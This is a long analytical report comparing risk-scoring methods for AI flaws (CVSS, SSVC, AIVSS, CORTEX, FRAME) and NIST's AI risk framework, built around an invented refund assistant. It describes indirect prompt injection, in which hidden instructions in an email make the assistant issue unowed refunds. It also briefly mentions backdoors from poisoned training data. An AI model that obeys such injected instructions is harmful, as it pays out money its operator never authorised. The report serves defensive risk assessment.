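Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, according to CyberScoop. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* adds that they must also check whether attackers have got in through the most dangerous flaws, since a patch rarely removes an intruder. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, and they must meet the new deadlines in every case by about 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its matching rules.

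CISA has committed to answering the last three questions for every CVE, so each agency should only have to work out whether the machine is exposed. But the security company VulnCheck found SSVC answers for only 45.8% of CVEs. For the rest, agencies would have to judge for themselves whether an attack can be automated and what its technical impact would be.

Only the exposure question, of the four, concerns the agency's own installation. Securin, another security company, points out that this question replaces a vaguer SSVC question about the organisation's context. A yes-or-no answer is easier to check but loses information, because a public web server that holds only opening hours gets the same answer as one that holds tax records.

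SSVC's general questions make sense for a flaw without a CVE, because they are about attackers and effects. CISA's directive is less flexible, since one of its criteria is whether a flaw is in the KEV catalogue, and a flaw without a CVE can never be listed there. A company that used the directive's method for its AI assistant would need to replace that criterion, perhaps by checking whether its own logs contain any attempts at the attack.

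Participants in the CVE Program also stressed at its July 2026 forum that more vulnerabilities don't necessarily mean more risk, and that exploitability, exposure and the organisation's context matter more as the number of records grows. The CVE Program recorded Ray Carney of Tenable, a security company, as saying that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists but isn't enough on its own for an organisation to decide what to fix first. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence argued that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number that attackers use.

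Saeed Abbasi of Qualys said that a weakness can become more significant in combination with other weaknesses or with conditions in its environment. He and the other speakers were not discussing flaws in models, but his remark fits agents particularly well. For example, an injected instruction that is a nuisance when it can only distort a summary can result in theft when the agent can pay out money.

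### An invented example: a retailer's refund assistant

Suppose a retailer has an assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. The retailer and all its figures are invented. To judge how much a flaw in the assistant matters, the retailer's security team has to answer questions beyond whether the public can reach a machine.

| Question | The retailer's answer |
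|---|---|
| Who can supply input? | Anyone who can send an email |
| What may the model do unaided? | Issue refunds of up to $200 |
| What data does it see? | Customers' emails and orders |
| Whom does an error harm? | The retailer if the assistant pays a false claim, a customer if it refuses a genuine one |
| Can the retailer undo the harm? | It can reverse a refusal, but a dishonest customer may not return the money |
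| What catches an error? | Nothing before the money leaves |

CVSS partly covers the questions about input and data through its attack vector and confidentiality impact metrics, but it covers the others much less. A manager could change the refund limit in a minute, without any new software and without the security team knowing. The questions also apply when there is no attacker. If the assistant misreads an honest complaint and refuses a refund, the customer loses money.

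The security team has two findings. Finding A is CVE-2025-32434, the flaw in PyTorch that lets a doctored weights file run an attacker's commands. Its base score is 9.3. However, the retailer loads only weights that it made and stores itself, so an attacker would first have to get into that storage.

Finding B is indirect prompt injection. A sender can hide instructions in an email to get the assistant to issue a refund the retailer doesn't owe. The attack succeeds in about 2% of attempts. The finding has no CVE identifier, and a CNA should not assign one because the retailer built the assistant for its own use.

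If the team sorts its work by published CVSS scores, A is at the top and B is not in the queue. Environmental metrics barely change this order. A has the same base metric values as the network device in FIRST's example, so changing the attack vector to local lowers its score to 8.6. Also requiring high privileges lowers it only to 8.4, which is still high.

The team could also score B itself, since the formula doesn't require a CVE identifier. Under version 3.1, if the team counts a false refund as a low impact on integrity, B would score 3.7 with high attack complexity or 5.3 with low, both far below A's score.

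An estimate in dollars gives a different picture of B. If the assistant receives 200 hostile emails a month:

- Successful attacks = 200 × 0.02 = 4 a month
- Cost with a $200 limit = 4 × $200 = $800 a month
- Cost with a $5,000 limit = 4 × $5,000 = $20,000 a month

Raising the limit makes the flaw 25 times as expensive, although the attack and its success rate have not changed. The estimate assumes that every successful email gets the full amount and that the number of hostile emails stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful, because a $5,000 prize would attract more attackers than a $200 one. The real cost with the higher limit could therefore be well above $20,000.

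A still matters. If a break-in through A would cost the retailer $1 million, A's expected cost would equal B's $800 a month if the chance of a break-in were 0.08% a month, or about 1% a year. An employee with a grudge or an outsider with a stolen password might make that chance realistic. With the $5,000 limit, the chance would have to be 2% a month for A to cost as much as B, which seems much too high for a flaw that requires access to the retailer's own storage.

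The retailer should upgrade PyTorch in any case, because the upgrade is quick. At the July forum, Chris Nims of Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it would take. According to the CVE Program, about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes from reviewers. When a fix takes so little work, a careful assessment of the context may be a waste of time. But this applies only to A. B has no patch, so the retailer has to decide how much of the risk to accept, and it can't do that sensibly without knowing how much the assistant is allowed to spend.

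### What context costs

Assessing context takes a lot of work. FIRST acknowledges that few if any outside sources can supply the data for environmental metrics, so analysts have to collect it from the rest of the business and keep it up to date. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* quotes a critic who expects organisations without the staff for this to leave the fields empty and use the supplier's score. FIRST's representative replied that a company can assess a system once and then apply the result to every CVSS score it receives.

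That reply is fair for a server that stays behind the same firewall for years, but weaker for an AI assistant whose permissions change often. If the retailer connected its assistant to the customer database next month, it would have to review most of the answers in its table. The retailer also needs figures that an equipment inventory doesn't contain, such as an attack's success rate, and someone has to run tests to get them.

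Contextual assessments are also hard to compare. In FIRST's example, the same flaw can score 9.3 at one company and 0.1 at another. Some of the difference comes from real safeguards, but FIRST does not list which safeguards justify which changes to the score, so two companies with identical defences could get different scores. An insurer or regulator who saw only the final scores could not tell whether a lower one reflected better safeguards or a more optimistic assessment.

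More worryingly, people can use context to justify doing nothing. Each change in FIRST's example sounds reasonable, but together they remove almost the entire score. Some also deserve more scrutiny. FIRST suggests that a company that encrypts all its workstations and servers can lower the confidentiality impact rating of many flaws at once. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, but a running server decrypts its data for the programs that use it, so an attacker who controls one of those programs can read the data too. A company that followed this suggestion could lower the score of a flaw that exposes all its customer records.

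The retailer's estimate for B is even easier to manipulate, because nobody knows exactly how many hostile emails arrive. A manager who doesn't want to spend money on the problem could assume 20 a month instead of 200, and the expected cost would fall to $80. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs raised a similar concern about CISA's directive. He asked who would make sure that agencies carry out real risk assessments and don't just tick boxes, given the cuts to CISA's budget and staff.

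Written records make this kind of abuse easier to detect. FIRST suggests documenting each change and perhaps having a manager approve it. The CVSS vector string also helps, because it shows the supplier's original answers next to the user's changes. If the supplier wrote "network" and the user wrote "local", an auditor can see the change and ask why. For B, the retailer would have to create such a record itself, noting the source of each figure and when someone last checked it.

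The problem of comparison is less serious than it looks, because a shared severity score and a local judgement of risk serve different purposes. A supplier has to describe a flaw to thousands of customers whose systems it has never seen, so it needs a scale that means the same to all of them. The retailer is deciding only what to do about its own assistant, and its judgement doesn't have to suit anyone else. FIRST takes a similar view of its adjusted scores, which it describes as more enriched than base scores but not more accurate.

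For A, the retailer has both kinds of information. The published score shows that a doctored file gives an attacker full control, and the retailer's own records show where its weight files come from. For B, it has only its own estimate. Another shop with a similar assistant would find no public record of the flaw and no score to start from. Systems such as AIVSS, which adapts CVSS to AI, are meant to fill this gap.

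## Scoring systems designed for AI

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises the CVSS score of a flaw in an AI agent according to how much the agent can do. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, develops AIVSS with volunteers from companies, universities and government. Two other proposals, CORTEX and FRAME, both from August 2025, don't start from a CVSS score.

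AIVSS is still a draft. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still gave 0.8 as the version in mid-2026. However, *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (AppSec Adventures, 2025) had reported that version 1.0 was due that year.

### How AIVSS calculates a score

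The scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score. Version 3.1 scores are not allowed because the two versions record harm to other systems differently. The scorer then rates the agent on ten factors, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in test or non-critical settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
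| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Uses natural language to look things up, not to act | Natural-language prompts directly drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Bases decisions on a broad range of signals |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary within strict limits | Results vary widely |
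| Opacity | Logs show why it acted | Logs are incomplete | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between accounts | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Can't change itself | Can update its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code |

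Two equations combine the factors with the base score:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. The default is 0.97. OWASP justifies the high default by pointing out that an attack on an agent is often just text, and that attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

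The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, tested ones that work reliably. The default is 1. The scorer rounds the result to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

Suppose a flaw has a base score of 5.0, the factors add up to 6, exploit code exists and the safeguards are partial:

- Uplift = (10 − 5.0) × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.91
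- AIVSS score = (5.0 + 2.91) × 0.83 = 6.57, which rounds to 6.6

Without safeguards, the score would be 7.9. The flaw is medium in the first case and high in the second.

### What the formula does to scores

Before the mitigation factor is applied, an AIVSS score is a weighted average of the base score and 10. The weight on 10 is the factor sum divided by 10, multiplied by the threat multiplier. In the worked case, that weight is 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.582, which leaves a weight of 0.418 on the base score of 5.0. The score is therefore 0.418 × 5.0 + 0.582 × 10 = 7.91. The flaw itself affects the score less when the agent is more capable.

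If all ten factors are 1 for an agent, the weight on the 10 is 0.97, so a flaw with a base score of 0 scores 9.7 and a flaw with a base score of 9.0 scores 10.0. A team using AIVSS to decide what to fix first in that agent would find every flaw rated critical.

A high base score can rise only slightly, because the uplift is a share of the gap between the base score and 10. A flaw with a base score of 9.4 can gain at most 0.6, even if the agent's capabilities make it far more dangerous than it would be in ordinary software.

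OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", but the final score can be lower. A flaw with a base score of 9.0, no agentic factors and strong safeguards scores 6.0 (9.0 × 0.67). No flaw can score above 6.7 with strong safeguards, so none can be rated high or critical. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether a team calls its own safeguards strong.

The mitigation factor can't go below 0.67 because OWASP holds that no safeguard can remove all the risk that agents' unpredictable behaviour adds. However, the factor multiplies the whole score, including the part from CVSS, so a flaw keeps two thirds of its score even if a company blocks the only route to it. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that the designers agreed on, and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

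OWASP also works through one scenario for each of its ten main risks to agents, with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Risk | CVSS base score | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Exploitation of a group of agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
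| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Unsafe interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The base scores span 7.3 points and all four severity bands. The AIVSS scores span 2.9 points, with seven risks rated critical and three rated high. Some of this clustering is reasonable, since OWASP chose scenarios that involve powerful agents. But the scale gives little help in prioritizing risks when missing log entries (8.3) score only 1.4 points below a compromised library that takes over a machine (9.7).

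The score rises most for goal manipulation, in which an attacker slowly steers an assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. It goes from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, for instance by shortening its memory, rather than concentrating on patching the flaw. The advice is sensible, but the arithmetic behind it is odd. The formula would still give 6.3 if a patch reduced the base score to 0, because most of the score describes the agent and would be the same for any minor flaw in it.

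In December 2025, OWASP asked the project's contributors which of the ten risks were most severe. They ranked access control violation first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. Yet goal manipulation has the lowest score in the table, while cascading failures, which they ranked near the bottom, has a score of 9.4. One scenario can't represent a whole category, so the mismatch doesn't prove that either ranking is wrong. But it makes the survey weak support for the formula, especially as the respondents had helped to develop AIVSS.

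### Equal weights and ordinal scores

The ten factors count equally. Remembering earlier sessions raises an agent's score as much as acting in production without approval, though the second is surely worse for most flaws. OWASP gives no evidence for equal weights, and its survey appendix even describes the method as "weighted".

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal: they rank flaws, but the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning. It therefore tells users not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. But the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies ratings that are also ordinal. Adding the factors is valid only if going from no memory to session memory is exactly as bad as going from session memory to permanent memory. CVSS 3.1 has the same weakness, but its designers at least adjusted their constants to match experts' ratings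 of real flaws.

The advice to use bands also makes their boundaries very important. OWASP considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses from medium to high, but not the larger difference between 7.0 and 8.9. In the worked example, changing one factor from 0 to 1 would change the unmitigated score by about 0.5, enough to move many flaws into another band.

### The agent or the flaw

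It is unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the particular attack. The scoring guide bases each rating on whether the agent has the characteristic, but the worked examples often base it on whether the characteristic matters to the scenario. In the supply-chain example, the language factor scores 0 because the attack doesn't involve natural language, regardless of how the agent normally uses it. In the impersonation example, several ratings describe the attacker's own deepfake agent.

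If the AIVSS factors describe the agent, every flaw in that agent has the same factor sum. With the same threat multiplier and safeguards, the flaws rank in the same order under AIVSS as under CVSS, with smaller gaps between their scores. If the factors describe the attack, the order can change, but two scorers have ten more judgements on which to disagree.

The retailer's refund assistant is a useful test. In finding B, a stranger's email makes the assistant pay a refund that the retailer doesn't owe. Suppose the team rates this as a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction and has a low impact on integrity. The CVSS 4.0 base score is 6.9. The assistant acts alone (1) and natural language drives its actions (1). It gets 0.5 each for tools, context, non-determinism and opacity, and 0 for the rest, so the factor sum is 4:

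- AIVSS score = 6.9 + (10 − 6.9) × 0.4 × 0.97 = 8.1

This is useful because the retailer now has a high score for a flaw that has no CVE identifier. But if a manager raises the refund limit from $200 to $5,000, the expected loss becomes at least 25 times as large while the score stays at 8.1. The score doesn't change because the assistant was already acting alone and its tools still have tight limits.

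If a human has to approve every refund, the autonomy factor falls to 0, but the score falls only to 7.8. The team might also count the approval step as a strong safeguard, which would lower the score to 5.2. OWASP's scoring steps don't prevent a team from counting the same safeguard twice.

AIVSS also has no input for an attack's success rate. The closest factor is non-determinism, which always raises the score. Suppose two agents differ only in that one obeys an injected instruction every time and the other obeys it 2% of the time. With a base score of 5.0 and other factors that add up to 5, the agent that always obeys scores 7.4 and the one that rarely obeys scores 7.9.

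### A change of formula

Scores also depend heavily on the AIVSS version. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, still used AIVSS 0.5 in August 2026. As the study applies it, version 0.5 averages the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplies the result by the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor. Only 8 of the study's 48 threats reach the high band.

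In one of its calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 becomes 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. AIVSS version 0.8 would give 9.3 for the same inputs. The flaw goes from medium to critical although nothing about it or the agent has changed, so anyone who quotes an AIVSS score needs to state the version. The newer result is easier to defend, since it would be strange for an agent's extra powers to lower a severe flaw's score.

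OWASP presents AIVSS as one input to a wider assessment. It maps AIVSS to the functions of the AI RMF, mainly as a source of measurements, and is drafting a decision tree based on SSVC to use alongside the scores.

### CORTEX

*CORTEX* covers a wider range of problems, including many that involve no attacker. It sorts failures into 29 groups, such as prompt injection, false outputs and discriminatory outcomes, and scores each group for a given type of system.

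The scorer rates likelihood and impact from 0 to 5. Likelihood depends on how often a group appears in the AI Incident Database, and impact on a judgement of how serious the harm is. Five other ratings run from 0 to 1: the sensitivity of the use (C), the level of governance (G), technical exposure (T), exposure of the deployment (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R). With the default weights, and with likelihood and impact rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

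- U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact)
- Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

For prompt injection in a general-purpose public chatbot, likelihood is 5 out of 5 and impact is 4 out of 5, so U is 0.909 and contributes 0.318 to the score. The other five ratings contribute 0.438, for a total of 0.756. This score is high, because the high range starts at 0.70 and the critical range at 0.85.

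The five ratings contribute the same 0.438 to every group, because the formula adds them to U instead of multiplying them by it. Two groups with a likelihood of 0 still score 0.438. The 29 scores run from 0.438 to 0.770, so no failure of this chatbot can be critical, and none can be minimal even if it never happens. In a medical diagnosis assistant with the default ratings, a failure with a likelihood of 0 would score 0.563, or moderate.

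The curve for U also flattens towards the top, which makes the most likely and harmful failures stand out less, the opposite of what *CORTEX* intends. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 (out of 25) adds 0.451 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041.

The governance rating, G, creates a stranger problem because a higher G raises the risk score. This is probably because G also measures how strictly the law regulates a use, and strictly regulated uses tend to be riskier. But an organisation that applies all four AI RMF functions also gets a higher G, 0.85 to 0.95 compared with 0.75 for the default chatbot. If a company improved its governance, its risk score would therefore rise unless better safeguards also lowered R. For example, if G rose from 0.75 to 0.90 and R fell from 0.60 to 0.45, the two changes would cancel out.

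*CORTEX* claims to be based on more than 1,200 incidents, but the counts for its 29 groups add up to 624. Even a full count would be a doubtful measure of likelihood. *CORTEX* acknowledges that its data suffer from underreporting and regional bias, and that it relies on expert judgement to assess impact.

Its main test is a simulation that varied the inputs slightly at random for ten of the groups and recalculated the score 1,000 times. For discriminatory outcomes, the median score was 0.769, compared with the original 0.770. This confirms that small changes in the inputs cause small changes in the score, as expected from a weighted sum, but it can't show that the inputs or weights are right. Some of the commentary also contradicts the formula. According to the commentary, lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised scores by 0.02 to 0.03, but the formula gives a fall of 0.0075.

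### FRAME

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) scores the attacks that a particular attacker could make on a particular system. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about the model, what the attacker can reach, and how bad various effects would be. FRAME then automatically produces a list of possible attacks, each with a score from 0 to 10.

The calculation combines three quantities for each attack:

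- Feasibility depends on the conditions the attack needs, such as access to training data. FRAME multiplies the ratings for these conditions, then rescales the result to between 0 and 1.
- The success rate comes from a database of published experiments. If no experiment matches the system closely, FRAME takes a weighted average of less similar ones.
- Impact rises with the number and severity of the effects.

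Feasibility times success rate gives a likelihood. FRAME calculates it separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign, and combines the two:

- Overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)
- Risk score = 10 × overall likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10

In FRAME, if the digital likelihood is 0.5 and the physical likelihood is 0.2, the overall likelihood is 0.6. With an impact of 0.8, the score is 4.8. Because FRAME multiplies likelihood by impact, an impossible attack scores 0. For example, attacks that require access to a model's internal workings score 0 if the attacker can see only its final decisions.

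One of the test systems ranks product reviews for an online shop, and the attacker is someone posing as a buyer. The top threat, with a score of 5.984, is that the attacker keeps submitting altered reviews and watches which ones rise. An attack that slows the system down comes third, at 2.849. Shapira and colleagues then modelled adversarial retraining, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks. They multiplied the top score by 0.3, the attack's success rate after retraining, which reduced it to 1.795. The slowdown attack then moved into first place.

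That step probably exaggerates the benefit, because the original score already includes a success rate, which the new rate should replace. If the attack originally worked 60% of the time, cutting the rate to 30% should halve the score to 2.99, and the attack would still rank first.

The success rates are also uncertain. A language model extracted them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers, so the database has less data on systems that process text. Researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work.

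Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, including a malware filter for email and a system that directs satellite beams. The systems' developers agreed with the top threats, and three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. This is better evidence than either AIVSS or CORTEX offers, but the experts saw FRAME's answers before they judged them and agreed on their ratings as a group. Because it is easy to approve a plausible list, the results would have been more convincing if each expert had ranked the threats alone before seeing FRAME's list.

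| | AIVSS 0.8 | CORTEX | FRAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | One flaw in an agent | 29 groups of failures in a type of system | Possible attacks on one system by one kind of attacker |
| Main inputs | CVSS 4.0 score, ten factors, threat and mitigation values | Incident counts, judged impact, five context ratings | Questionnaire and published success rates |
| Result | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | Ranked list, each attack 0 to 10 |
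| Support | Worked examples and a contributor survey | Simulation of its own inputs | Opinions of system developers and three experts |

### Whether the scores predict anything

Each system includes something that a CVSS base score leaves out. AIVSS includes the agent's memory and freedom to act, FRAME includes success rates and the position of a particular attacker, and CORTEX can score harm that occurs without a security breach. For example, a biased hiring model has a CVSS score of 0, but it would get a critical score of 0.86 from CORTEX with the default ratings for recruitment and the highest likelihood and impact. That is more sensible than 0, although a harmless failure in the same model would still get 0.53.

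None of the three systems has been shown to predict which flaws attackers will exploit or how much harm will follow. OWASP, *CORTEX*, and Shapira and colleagues report no comparison between their scores and later attacks or losses. EPSS, by contrast, must rank flaws before its developers know which ones attackers will try to exploit.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) provides a model for a more basic comparison. It applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an exploitability index to the same 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Such comparisons at least show where scoring systems disagree, and they can disagree widely on AI threats. *LLM in the Middle* rated one set of threats with both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating, which also considers attackers' motives. The OWASP method rated six threats as critical, and CVSS rated none as critical. Without data on what happened later, nobody can tell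 which ratings were more accurate.

Such data will be hard to collect for AI, since many flaws have no identifier and a successful prompt injection may look like normal use. Consistency would be much easier to test. Several teams could independently score the same flaws in the same agents. If one team often rated a flaw "medium" when another rated it "critical", that would be a good reason not to rely on the scores, even without data on attacks.

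## Assigning responsibility and describing the deployment: the Govern and Map functions

An organisation that uses the AI RMF has to answer for itself, in writing, questions that can't be settled with a score, such as how much fraud the retailer should tolerate from its refund assistant and who in the company should decide. The Govern function covers rules and responsibilities across the whole organisation. The Map function covers what a single system does, what it connects to and whom it could harm.

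### How NIST built the framework

NIST defines risk in terms of an event's likelihood and consequences, but doesn't prescribe a formula for combining them. The consequences can be good as well as bad, so an assessment should also cover what the system is useful for. CVSS has no metric for benefits and doesn't need one, because a flaw such as a memory error has none. But a company deciding whether to keep an AI assistant has to weigh its benefits against its harms.

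The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. CVSS covers security fairly well and three others partly or barely. It covers the remaining three only if the scorer stretches a definition.

| Characteristic | What it means in practice | Closest counterpart in CVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job accurately and consistently | None, unless the scorer counts a wrong output as a loss of integrity |
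| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Safety values in version 4.0, for injury and death only |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, and recovers from them | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus an optional recovery metric |
| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them | Very little, though integrity includes non-repudiation |
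| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means | None |
| Privacy-enhanced | People keep their anonymity and some control over information about them | Confidentiality, when someone obtains data without permission |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The system does not discriminate or make existing disadvantages worse | None |

Confidentiality in CVSS covers only part of privacy, so treating the two as equivalent can mislead. If a shop's model infers from a customer's orders that she is pregnant, it has revealed something she never told the shop. Confidentiality in the CVSS sense is still intact, because nobody has read a file without permission.

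The characteristics can also conflict. An assistant that refused every refund would be very hard to defraud but useless to honest customers. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the other characteristics. It leaves each organisation to weigh those others for its own use and to justify the result openly.

NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories, and those into 72 subcategories (19 for Govern, 18 for Map, 22 for Measure and 13 for Manage). Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as having a properly resourced way to keep an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6). NIST does not intend the list as a checklist, and an organisation can use all the subcategories or choose among them. Most organisations would start with Govern, continue with Map, and return to both whenever the system or its surroundings change.

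An organisation can also write a profile, which adapts the framework to a particular use. One method is to write two profiles and compare them to see what work remains. The current profile describes how the organisation manages AI risk today, and the target profile describes what it wants to achieve. The retailer's current profile might record that nobody keeps a list of its AI systems, and its target profile might require a named person to update such a list every month.

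### The state of the framework in December 2026

On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 1.0's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Version 1.0 remains the latest finished text until NIST completes the new version.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence", but that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". The new name is therefore no reason to think that NIST has stopped covering ordinary chatbots and classifiers.

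An image published with the draft shows the same four functions, so an organisation that has arranged its records by function can probably keep them that way. The subcategories may change more. NIST changes the first digit of the version number only for a major revision.

Some of the changes should follow from the AI Action Plan's instruction to remove references to certain topics, including diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) still listed this among its tasks in March. The most obvious target in version 1.0 is the category Govern 3, which begins with workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST's summary of the instruction does not mention harmful bias, so the framework could keep testing a hiring model for discrimination. However, a broad reading of "diversity, equity and inclusion" could still lead to cuts to some of the guidance on fairness.

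NIST's profiles are also at different stages. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, covers risks particular to models that produce text, images or other content, and proposes actions to manage those risks. In mid-2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed this profile, with no replacement. For critical infrastructure, such as power and water, NIST had published only a concept note, dated 7 April 2026. The page listed no profile for agents, so the retailer would have to adapt the Generative AI Profile to an assistant that can also pay out money.

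The Cyber AI Profile, or IR 8596, has a similar name but adapts a different framework, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. That framework is a general guide to protecting computer systems, and the profile adds priorities for AI. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft in December and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. The draft's three focus areas are securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attacks that use AI. A retailer could use the first to protect its assistant from intruders, but none of the three covers customers who don't get a refund they are owed. NIST has also been working on overlays that adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

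### Govern: who decides, and how much risk to accept

The subcategories of Govern are short and general, and NIST mostly lets the organisation decide what form its records take. The right-hand column of this table gives plausible examples of these records.

| Subcategory | What the organisation does | What it might leave on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.1 | Works out which laws apply to its AI systems | A list of legal duties, with the person who checks each one |
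| Govern 1.3 | Decides how much risk management a system needs, given its risk tolerance | A rule that any system able to spend money needs a full assessment |
| Govern 1.6 | Keeps an inventory of AI systems | A list of systems with their owners, purposes and permissions |
| Govern 2.1 | Makes roles and lines of communication clear | Names and contact details for each decision |
| Govern 2.3 | Makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk | A dated decision with an executive's signature |
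| Govern 4.3 | Arranges for testing, spotting incidents and sharing information | A test plan and an incident log |
| Govern 6.1 | Sets policies for the risks of other companies' software, models and data | Conditions that a supplier has to meet |
| Govern 6.2 | Plans for failures in high-risk systems from other companies | Instructions for working without the supplier |

Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its goals. NIST does not set a level, but laws or industry rules may. Suppose the retailer's assistant saves $3,000 a month in staff time, and the operations director is willing to lose a tenth of that to people who manipulate the assistant. The tolerated fraud loss is $300 a month.

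The estimated loss from prompt injection, $800 a month, is well above the tolerance. With the same 200 hostile emails and $200 refunds, the success rate would have to fall from 2% to:

- $300 ÷ (200 × $200) = 0.0075, or 0.75%

The director also records that $300 is an average rather than a ceiling, because the number of false refunds would vary by chance. At a success rate of 0.75%, the retailer would expect 1.5 false refunds a month. If the attempts were independent, two or more would succeed in about 44% of months, and the loss in those months would be at least $400. A manager who treated $300 as a ceiling would raise the alarm almost every other month, although nothing had changed.

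A tolerance well below the break-even point gives the retailer time to react before the assistant costs more than it saves. That margin is useful even though the assistant still saves the retailer $2,200 a month at $800, because the $800 is a rough estimate and attackers who discover that the trick works may send many more emails.

A tolerance expressed in dollars is easier to compare with other business risks. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance that encourages organisations to describe technology risks, including AI risks, in financial, mission and reputational terms. An executive who doesn't know whether 6.9 is a worrying CVSS score can still compare $800 a month in false refunds with what the shops lose to theft.

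The retailer next decides who may accept a risk. It makes its head of customer service the assistant's owner. She may accept expected fraud losses of up to $300 a month, and only the operations director may accept more. The current estimate is above her limit, so she has to reduce the loss, switch off automatic refunds or ask the director to accept the higher loss.

The owner also has to approve any change to the refund limit and tell the security team about it, so that nobody can raise the limit unnoticed.

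The inventory is useful because ordinary security tools can miss many important details about an AI system. A scanner may detect that a server has an old version of PyTorch, but it won't normally report that the model on that server can issue refunds. The retailer's entry for the assistant should therefore include its owner, purpose, model version, data sources and permissions, and the date someone last checked these details. Compiling the inventory may also uncover unexpected systems, such as a chatbot that the marketing team bought with a company card and connected to the customer mailing list.

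When an organization uses another company's model, the supplier knows how it trained and tested the model but often doesn't know how the organization will use it, and the organization may get little information about the tests. NIST warns that the two may also measure risk differently or tolerate different amounts of it.

Suppose the retailer made its weights by fine-tuning another company's open model on old customer emails. The original model could contain a backdoor from poisoned training data, even if the retailer downloaded it in a safe file format. Under Govern 6.1, the retailer could require a description of the training data and a way to report problems before it uses such a model. Under Govern 6.2, it could write down how staff would handle refunds by hand if they had to switch the assistant off.

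A written policy can't fully settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. NIST held a workshop on incidents involving AI in May, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. Until those responsibilities are clearer, the retailer should check what its contracts and licences promise, because the developer of a free open model may have promised nothing.

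### Map: what the system does and whom it affects

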